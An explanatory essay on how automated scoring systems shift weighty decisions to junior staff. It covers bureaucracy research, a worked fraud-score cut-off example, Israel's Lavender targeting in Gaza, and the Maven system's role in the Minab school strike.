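# How automated decision systems pass weighty choices to junior staff

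## Discretion, cut-offs and activity targets

Automated decision systems are computer programs that score, sort or decide cases for an organisation. Benefits agencies use them to pick claims for investigation, health insurers to predict how long a patient will need care, social media companies to remove posts, and armies to nominate targets. Someone still has to set the score at which the program reports a match, upload the list of names it checks, or click "approve" on the results, and that person is often a junior employee with a set quantity of work to get through.

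Suppose an analyst has worked at a benefits agency for two years. The agency's software scores each of a million claimants for suspected fraud, and the agency suspends payments to everyone who scores above 90 until an investigator has read their file. The investigators have cleared their queue and the analyst's manager wants more cases by Friday, so the analyst lowers the cut-off from 90 to 75. Nearly 25,000 more people temporarily lose their income, although the law has not changed.

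The analyst has used discretion, the freedom to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. In 1969 the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defined it as an official's liberty to choose between "possible courses of action and inaction" (quoted in Goldsmith and Yang, 2025, *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*). Inaction belongs in the definition because leaving the number at 90 would also have been a choice.

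The analyst is an *operator*, someone who runs an automated system day to day but did not design it or set its purpose. The number 90 is a *cut-off* (many sources write "threshold"), the score above which the system treats a person, building or post as a hit. A cut-off is one kind of *input*, meaning anything an operator can change that alters the result, such as a list of names, an answer on a form or a prompt. The manager's tally of new cases is an *activity metric*, which counts work done but doesn't measure whether it was right. An investigator who upholds a suspension because the score was high, although a payslip in the file explains everything, shows *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

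### Front-line staff as policy makers

The idea that junior staff make policy predates automated decision systems. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) wrote about American teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. He called them street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Legislatures pass the laws, but in his account much of public policy comes out of the "crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". It does so because individual decisions add up. An officer who overlooks an offence decides only one person's case, but if most officers in the force overlook it, the offence becomes legal in practice.

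Lipsky also explained why managers cannot abolish this freedom. Many situations are too complicated for written instructions, and the public wants teachers and judges to respond to the person in front of them. Rulebooks are often so long and contradictory that staff have to choose which rules to enforce. Staff also have too little time for their caseloads, so they invent shortcuts, some of which violate official policy but are needed to keep the agency running. He thought clerks' control was limited, because senior officials and politicians still set the level of a benefit and the categories of people who can claim it.

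Lipsky's chapter on performance measures bears most directly on automation. Supervisors can seldom tell whether a discretionary decision was good, so they count things they can measure, such as arrests per month, cases closed and home visits. Staff then adapt their work to what is counted. The sociologist Peter Blau had observed that when an employment agency began to judge its counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, the counsellors turned to the clients who were easiest to place. Lipsky noted that police officers could fill a traffic-ticket quota in a single day, or reduce "serious crime" by recording burglaries as larcenies. Housing inspectors could inspect more buildings by spending less time in each.

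The analyst with the fraud scores is doing what the housing inspector did. But an inspector who hurries still has to visit every building, so the working day limits the damage, while the analyst has no such limit.

### The move to system designers

In large agencies, computers seemed at first to take power away from the front line. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch public services through several decades of automation. Before the mid-1960s, the officials who awarded student grants knew most of their applicants and decided nearly everything themselves. One department head refused money to a student he had seen arriving by car. Women could receive less than men, on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Then the agency brought in computers, at first to store records and print letters, and found that to automate one step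 it had to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Ten years later students were starting to enter the data themselves.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly, in 1990. Until then, a police officer stopped the driver and might give only a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later weigh the circumstances. Cameras and a central collection agency replaced this procedure with a fixed fine. A driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might have paid less before, but the new law did not allow that reduction.

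Bovens and Zouridis described a shift from street-level bureaucracy to "screen-level" bureaucracy, in which officials work inside the computer's templates, and then to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which no official handles the ordinary case. Discretion then moves to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into a decision tree. When a term is vague, they choose one meaning that applies to every case. For example, the designers of the student-grant system built in an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected.

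The paper limits its argument to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow the same course. It also reports an early instance of automation bias, which Groothuis and Svensson found in comparable Dutch agencies. Most errors there arose where an expert system gave officials only partial support, because the officials relied on it too heavily.

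Eighteen years later Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, kept the thesis and extended it to data analysts, who look for patterns in the records and decide what counts as a risk. By then a computer alone was deciding about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year. But two of the chapter's observations count against the thesis. In complex areas of law, staff can still manipulate the information they feed into the system, while management no longer supervises individual decisions and checks only the quantity of "production".

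Researchers have long disputed whether digital tools reduce front-line discretion. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, set out the two main positions. According to the curtailment thesis, software reduces or removes front-line workers' freedom to decide, while according to the enablement thesis, it gives them information and resources that help them decide better. Later writers added a continuation thesis, according to which staff keep using their own judgement by adjusting, ignoring or working around the system's recommendations. In a 2007 study of Dutch subsidies, Jorna and Wagenaar found that discretion had become invisible because the system recorded each decision but not how much judgement had gone into it.

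Northcott (2025), in *Automating street-level discretion*, described the extent of automation's influence on discretion as unclear, despite the volume of research. Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital Discretion*, found 44 articles to review up to January 2017, and Johansson (2025), in *Research on digital discretion*, reviewed 168. The influence probably depends on the kind of work. Putri and Syahrina, in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, compared 21 empirical studies in 2026 and found that discretion was curtailed most in employment services, where decisions were already highly standardised, and persisted most in policing. That ranking is uncertain because 13 of the 21 studies concern welfare and public health and only one concerns policing.

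Part of the difficulty is that most of this research is about officials handling single cases. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an organisation, drawing on the sociologist Michel Crozier's older idea that rigid rules push discretion towards whatever they leave uncertain. In a scoring system, one obvious uncertainty is where to set the cut-off. The program can rank a million people from most to least suspicious, but the ranking does not determine how many of them the agency should act against.

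### A downward path and three rivals

Automation can therefore, in principle, move discretion down as well as up. The claim has three steps:

1. The system makes each further decision cheap. Once a program has scored everyone, acting on the next thousand names costs the organisation almost nothing.
2. Leaders who see this capacity ask for volume, usually through an activity metric.
3. The input that yields volume lies within an operator's reach, and the operator changes it.

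Any of these can fail. Investigators may be so scarce that extra names are useless, leaders may reward accuracy, or only the vendor may be able to change the cut-off. The claim also requires that the junior person operating the system had a real choice, with a different outcome both available and permitted.

Bovens and Zouridis offer one rival explanation, that discretion moves up to the designers. On this view, the analyst has little freedom compared with the people who chose the data, defined "fraud" and built a screen with an adjustable number. The designers' choices are also harder to undo. Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that a front-line official could soften a rule for one claimant, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

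Discretion may also disappear. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s were formally responsible for every award, but in practice they pressed a button. If an official has nothing to adjust and never departs from the recommendation, their signature is weak evidence of who made the decision. Formal review does not necessarily help. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The survey found that such oversight often gives no meaningful control and may only lend legitimacy to the output.

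The remaining rival explanation is that leaders kept their discretion all along and subordinates merely take the blame. Zouridis and colleagues observe that the formal structure of authority does not change when an agency automates, and that a minister or top manager must still decide on a new application or data link. A leader who knows how the system works, sets the target and accepts the results has made the important choice, even if someone else typed the number.

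In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected. Her main historical example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a front-page headline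 in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that the blame went no further than them.

More recent writers apply the idea to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for missing a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation, and *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) that of an operator blamed for approving a triage category they had no way to check. People also assigned responsibility in this lopsided way in four experiments by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. About 1,800 participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans and divided the responsibility on a 100-point scale. They put 7 to 14 points more on the human employee when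 the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as that employee. The scenarios were invented and came from a single line of business, whereas real inquiries have documents and witnesses. Still, the result suggests that even if everyone blames the operator, this is poor evidence that the operator made the decision.

The downward claim and the crumple zone look alike because both end with the harm attributed to a junior employee, but they differ in whether that employee had room to choose. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a person whom an organisation holds accountable needs both discretion and something to lose, and that people in a moral crumple zone have only the second. Telling the two apart in a real case requires finding out what the operator could see and change, and what would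 have happened to an operator who refused.

### What a looser cut-off adds

In this invented example, the benefits agency has 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 20,000 have committed fraud. With the strict cut-off of 90, the software correctly flags half of the fraudsters, or 10,000 people, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 980,000 claimants, or 980 people. The list therefore has 10,980 names, and about 9% of them are wrong.

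At a cut-off of 75, the software flags 80% of the fraudsters, or 16,000 people. It also flags 2% of the 980,000 honest claimants, or 19,600 people. Honest claimants therefore make up 55% of the 35,600 names on the list.

| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off | Added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 10,000 | 16,000 | 6,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 980 | 19,600 | 18,620 |
| Total flagged | 10,980 | 35,600 | 24,620 |
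| Share wrong | 9% | 55% | 76% |

The last column describes what the analyst did. Moving the number from 90 to 75 added 24,620 people, and about 76% of them had done nothing wrong. Names added to meet a quota are worse than the average name on the list. This follows from how scoring works. A useful score puts the likeliest fraudsters at the top, so anyone who wants a longer list has to reach down to people against whom the evidence is weaker. (If the score were worthless, the added names would be no worse than the others, but then the agency should not be using it.)

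There are 49 honest claimants for every fraudster. If the software flags a share *t* of the fraudsters and a share *f* of the honest claimants, the list contains 49 × *f*/*t* honest claimants for each fraudster. This ratio is about 0.1 at the strict cut-off and 1.2 at the loose one. For just the names added by loosening the cut-off, *f* is 1.9% and *t* is 30%, so the ratio is 3.1.

An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the cut-off at which it was measured. After a test at 90, the agency could truthfully have reported that 91% of its hits were correct, but the manager could not have used that figure to judge the list at 75. An activity metric hides the drop in accuracy completely because it counts only cases opened. Those have more than tripled, while the number of fraudsters found has risen by 60% and the number of honest people flagged has risen twentyfold.

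Loosening the cut-off may sometimes be justified, since the agency does find 6,000 more fraudsters. Whether finding them justifies 18,620 mistakes depends on what happens to the people flagged. A letter asking for a payslip is less serious than a suspended income, and both are far less serious than a place on a list of bombing targets, like the one the Israeli army drew up in Gaza with a scoring system called Lavender. Somebody should weigh these consequences before the cut-off changes, and an analyst who has to fill a queue by Friday is badly placed to do it.

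How much the analyst decided also depends on how precise the manager's request was. If the manager had asked for exactly 35,600 names, only one cut-off would have produced them, and the analyst could only have decided whether to obey. The manager would have fixed both the cut-off and the 55% error rate, perhaps without knowing that either existed. A request for "more" names leaves the analyst some real discretion, because a range of cut-offs would satisfy it.

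## Choosing bombing targets in Gaza with Lavender

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240, and the Israeli military began bombing Gaza the same day. The most detailed account of how it chose people to bomb is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. Its six anonymous sources were Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. Officers said they worked under a demand for "more" names in the first weeks of the war. The military disputes much of what the sources told Abraham.

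### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom its lawyers allowed it to kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before each killing, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man held a senior post, find his address and find out when he was there. After 7 October, the officers said, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

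Lavender supplied names of potential targets by rating almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another militant group. The program learned from data on known members and looked for people whose data looked similar. The commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had described such a machine in a 2021 book. His examples of features that could raise a person's rating included changing phones every few months and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

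Human Rights Watch (2024) studied official statements, press reports and a lecture by a Unit 8200 data scientist, and concluded that Lavender or a similar system uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, programmers supply examples of known members of a group but no confirmed non-members, so the program can only estimate who else belongs from their resemblance to the known members.

People went on the list when their rating passed a cut-off. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, or 1.6% of the population. Most of those listed were supposedly junior militants. An officer then checked each name, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

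Officers then entered names from Lavender's list into "Where's Daddy?", a program that tracked people and alerted a targeting officer when one of them arrived at the family house. The officer marked the house for bombing. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the permitted limit, the air force could destroy it, usually at night with the family inside. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm further technical details. It also warned that phone location data cannot reliably show who is in a building, especially in a war where people often change phones. Abraham's sources recalled several strikes on homes when the intended target was not there.

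A separate system, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. These include military sites such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", large civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock the population. According to media sources cited by RUSI, a British defence think tank, an analyst confirms the Gospel's proposal and a commander then approves or rejects it. Lavender proposes people rather than buildings, so it also needed a program to track their movements.

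### The military's reply

In April 2024 the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) told the *Guardian* that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF (2024) later published a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. In it, the IDF says that a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm in that case before deciding whether to strike. The IDF also says that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the only basis for naming a target.

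The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that one of its commanders gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The commander, who headed AI and data science at Unit 8200, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Abraham obtained the slides, which show that the tool rated Palestinians by their similarity to known Hamas members. The tool may not have been Lavender, but the military evidently had a system that made such predictions.

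The rest of the reply concerns rules, whereas Abraham's sources described practice, so both accounts could be accurate. The officers say the army told them they did not need to look further into each name. But if the rules required a full examination and officers spent only seconds on each name, the officers would appear to have broken the rules. The blame would then fall on some of the most junior people in the chain, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

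Some scholars treat the tools as preliminary. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Lavender as a classifier that presents profiles to an analyst. If its makers define a Hamas member loosely, for example as a man of fighting age connected to somebody in Hamas's administration, a match does little to show whether an attack would be lawful. On this view, the important decision comes later. After the first reports on the Gospel, a RUSI analyst similarly argued that such a model had a limited role. But in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the same analyst acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The program's design cannot settle the dispute, because whether a score is preliminary depends on what people do after reading it.

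Human Rights Watch agrees with the military that these tools are not autonomous weapons, because a human decides separately whether to attack. But it found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that nobody can properly check how the machine-learning tools reach their results. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, while a suspicion score creates the opposite presumption. The organisation concluded that Israeli forces would be violating those laws if officers acted on the scores without enough scrutiny and civilians died. It could not document when or where the military had used each tool.

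Six officers are also a small sample of a large army, and their memories conflict on timing. Sources said that the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it, mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the army stopped this bombing at about the time it approved automatic use of the lists.

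### What commanders decided

The officers' accounts place the main choices at several levels:

| Choice | Who made it, according to the officers |
|---|---|
| Treat every member of the armed wing as a target | Army leadership |
| Accept Lavender's lists without checking the intelligence behind them | Army leadership |
| Number of civilians a strike may kill | Army leadership |
| Examples from which Lavender learned | Military data science team |
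| Cut-off score | Unclear |
| Accept or reject a name | Intelligence officers |
| Whom to track to their homes | Relatively low-ranking officers |

Before Lavender produced any names, the army decided to target junior members, which multiplied the possible strikes. It then approved wholesale use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, sources said, officers had to treat a name from Lavender essentially as an order.

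Commanders also set how many civilians officers could kill along with one junior militant. Abraham's sources said the limit was 15 or 20 in the first weeks. B., a senior officer, recalled that commanders lowered it to five after a week, which made it difficult to bomb a man at home with his family, and then raised it again.

The *New York Times* reported a similar figure, based on a much larger group of witnesses. Kingsley (2024) reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each airstrike. The reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped to select and vet targets, according to Country News.

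That order moved discretion down the ranks without software. According to the *Times*, as quoted by Political Wire, it gave the authority to mid-ranking officers, who had never had so much leeway. American practice against Islamic State was much stricter. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians, and that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. In Gaza, the leadership set the limit and let mid-ranking officers decide whether to go up to it in each strike.

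Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on the junior militants Lavender had marked, because precision bombs were expensive and scarce. Unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house, which made the strikes deadlier. The IDF replied that such bombs are standard in developed militaries and that the clear majority of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

The demand for more targets also came from above. B. said that people constantly pressured him and his colleagues, shouting, "Bring us more targets." Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972 Magazine, traces the demand to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, citing the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*. About two days into the war, army chief of staff Herzi Halevi told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why the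 figure was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army reported that it had attacked 15,000 targets, or nearly 430 a day.

On 8 October a further order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at the US military academy at West Point, told the *Times* that mid-ranking officers might treat this limit as a quota to fill, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2024).

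### Training data and the cut-off

Some of the discretion lay with technical staff. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Lavender's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. This made Lavender more likely to rate highly people who communicated as civilians do. The team's choice affected every later score, and an officer checking names had no practical way to correct it. Bovens and Zouridis had found that the designers of the Dutch student-grant system held the same kind of power.

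It is harder to tell who set the cut-off. B. said that on days when nobody's rating was high enough to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He added that a broader definition of a Hamas operative sometimes included police officers and civil defence staff, on whom he thought it a shame to waste bombs. But B. was a senior officer, and his "we" could mean his own targeting room or the whole intelligence branch. The Unit 8200 lecturer, who commanded a data science centre, also used "we" when he explained who determines the threshold. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, says "officers" set it but doesn't give their rank.

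No published testimony describes a junior officer lowering Lavender's cut-off. B.'s account is better evidence of why the cut-off was lowered than of who lowered it. The army had run short of targets, and it had learned nothing new about the people whose scores fell between the old and new cut-offs.

### Twenty seconds per name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts could finish in about eight days. The army could therefore have checked each name for longer if it had been willing to slow down or assign the staff. Another officer defended the short check, saying that a junior militant is not worth an analyst's time in a war and that he was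 willing to live with the resulting mistakes.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people. If the sample used to estimate that rate had 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The cut-off for marking someone could matter more than this sampling error. Since 37,000 was the peak, the army had presumably set a low cut-off at the time, and names added by lowering a cut-off are wrong more often than the rest. If the sample came from a stricter list, 3,700 is too low. The figure also counts everyone wrongly marked, many of whom the army may never have attacked. The 15,000 targets the army reported striking by 10 November included buildings as well as people.

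The 20-second check could not catch most of these mistakes. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The reviewer checked only that the person was male, often by listening to a voice, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. According to B., the most common error happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and any of them would pass the check.

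Human Rights Watch lists automation bias among the dangers of these tools. The term doesn't quite fit B.'s case, because the army had removed the requirement to look at the underlying intelligence, and an officer who sees no contrary evidence can't be accused of ignoring it. Officers had largely lost their discretion at this step, as the Dutch grant officials had.

B. did not think this was entirely bad. He had lost people himself on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving officers may well choose worse targets than a program does, which is a reason to use scores but not to check each one for only 20 seconds.

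### The tracking list

The clearest case of a choice passing to junior officers concerns "Where's Daddy?". One source told Abraham that relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to enter into the tracking systems, and that the list grew whenever the pace of killing slowed. He had once acted "totally of my own accord" and entered "something like 1,200 new targets" because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect he thought it "a serious decision", and he said that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

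This case shows all three steps of the downward path. Adding names took almost no effort, since another source described copying and pasting them from Lavender's lists by the hundred. The army's leaders wanted more strikes, and the officer had access to the input that would produce them. He also had a real choice, since by his account nobody had told him to add 1,200 names, and he mentions no rule against adding only 200 or none.

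At the army's average pace, 1,200 targets amounted to nearly three days of strikes. The danger to civilians depended on both how many names this officer added and how many civilian deaths commanders allowed for each name. If all 1,200 were supposed junior militants and the limit was 15 civilians for each, he had raised the number of civilian deaths the rules allowed by up to 18,000. The real toll from these names must have been far lower, because the army would not have found everyone at home and many households had fewer than 15 civilians.

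The tracking list may also explain why two other witnesses seem to contradict each other. B. remembered running out of targets, while C. said the targets never ended because another 36,000 were always waiting. A name on Lavender's list led to a strike on a home only after someone had started tracking the person and the program had located him there, so officers could run short of houses to bomb while they still had tens of thousands of names.

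This is only B.'s testimony, and what he said about decisions at high levels is weaker evidence than what he said about himself, since a low-ranking officer doesn't see everything that generals decide. But he admitted to something serious when he could have blamed a superior. How much he decided also depends on what happened after he added a name. According to the IDF, a commander weighs every strike separately, so adding a name would only start the army's search for that person. B. said that a marked man became a target as soon as he was at home, subject to an estimate of the civilian deaths, which would make the officer's addition close to a final decision.

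### Testimony and disputes since 2024

Abraham has since co-directed a documentary on the subject, *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It describes interviews over three years with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. These witnesses are not independent of the original six, because the directors had already published some of the testimonies in their earlier investigations.

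The *Guardian* put the film online on 7 December 2026, and the military disputed its allegations (i24NEWS, *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA*, 2026). In an opinion article, *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) questioned whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. This objection is strong against an intelligence officer who explains what the general staff intended, but much weaker against an officer who describes the names he entered himself.

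Critics of the film also argue that it misrepresents a system meant to reduce casualties. The IDF had earlier told the *Washington Post*, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything minimised collateral damage. Ben Daniel replies that more precise strikes can be used to justify many more of them. Both claims can be true, because total deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths in each. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 a month earlier. Neither total shows how many people died in strikes on targets Lavender had identified.

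In September 2026 the German news site netzpolitik.org reported on an analysis that found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, and discussed the consequences with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026).

Abraham and Szor stress that their film is about orders and policies, not deviations from them. Soon after the first investigation, experts had similarly argued in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* that the killing resulted from human decisions throughout the chain of command. The evidence supports this view for most of the choices in this case. The leadership decided who counted as a target, how many civilians a strike could kill and how little checking a name required, and the officer who added 1,200 names was meeting a demand he had not created.

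The decision was still his own, and the IDF's published procedure might not have caught it. That procedure requires approval for each target and again for each strike, but mentions no approval for the number of people being tracked. Ben Daniel points out that the laws of war also apply to attacks one at a time. Adding 1,200 names need not change the assessment of any single strike, so the total can rise without anyone approving the increase.

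## The Maven system and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan its strikes. Like Lavender, Maven lets a small staff process targets very quickly. But the evidence published so far suggests that senior commanders made the choices that led to the strike, so it is a hard test of the claim that automation passes such choices to junior staff.

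### From a map to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to sort drone footage by computer, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Google worked on it until 2018, when more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Palantir then took over. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a new five-year contract would extend the program to thousands of users at five military commands.

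Kevin Baker describes how it works in Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay from March 2026 that he based on Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material for soldiers. A target goes through these steps:

1. The user looks at a map on which image-recognition programs have marked possible targets, with a measure of confidence.
2. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection and put it in the queue.
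3. The target moves from left to right across columns on a screen, like a task on an office planning board. The columns represent stages of the decision and the rules on when troops may attack.
4. Maven ranks the available combinations of aircraft (or other launcher) and weapon, and an officer picks one.
5. Depending on who the user is, Maven either sends the target to another officer for approval or passes it on for the strike.

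Staff previously had to move data by hand between eight or nine systems. The fifth step matters most for discretion because somebody has to decide which users need a second officer's approval.

Baker also reports that about 2,000 people worked on targeting for the whole theatre of war during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Using Maven, 20 soldiers handled the same volume in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that an American army corps began in 2020. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving in staff, since an exercise is easier than a war and the 20 soldiers depended on intelligence that many other people had gathered. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

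Much of the early coverage of Minab focused on whether Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, had picked the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets, although it worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Baker considers the language model a minor addition from late 2024 that summarises documents and answers questions, and says the Pentagon could easily replace it with another. Palantir's chief technology officer said in October that the Pentagon had already done so, with no effect on operations (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his claim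 fits Baker's account.

Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. But the error at Minab probably did not come from either the image recognition or the language model, because the building had been on an American target list for years.

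### An old entry in the target database

The school stood on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as a military facility. According to Baker, nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

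At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

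The *New York Times* reported that the satellite imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the walls and the playground. The age of the images alone would not explain the mistake, and somebody must also have failed to examine them closely or compare them with older ones.

American doctrine includes a further, optional check called target vetting, in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, asked for it before the strike on Minab.

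O'Connor's *Newsweek* article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After a month the total was 13,000, or about 430 a day, roughly the rate Israel reported in the first weeks in Gaza. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. According to Just Security, between 170 and 264 pupils were there at the time.

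Counts of the dead differ too. O'Connor, writing on 26 November, gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Just Security puts the toll at 165 or more, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. Airwars, a conflict research group, says in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that it publicly recorded the names and ages of the dead. Such a list is easier to verify than a total because other researchers can check it person by person.

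### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The database entry explains why the school was on a list, but not why the military attacked without checking the list first. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform prompting staff to reverify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

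The first two steps of the downward path occurred here. Maven had made each additional target easy to process, and leaders wanted a large number of them quickly. The third step is missing, since no junior operator is known to have loosened anything. The volume came from setting aside the requirement to re-verify old intelligence, and according to CNN's sources, senior commanders did that. This supports the rival explanation that leaders kept the discretion throughout.

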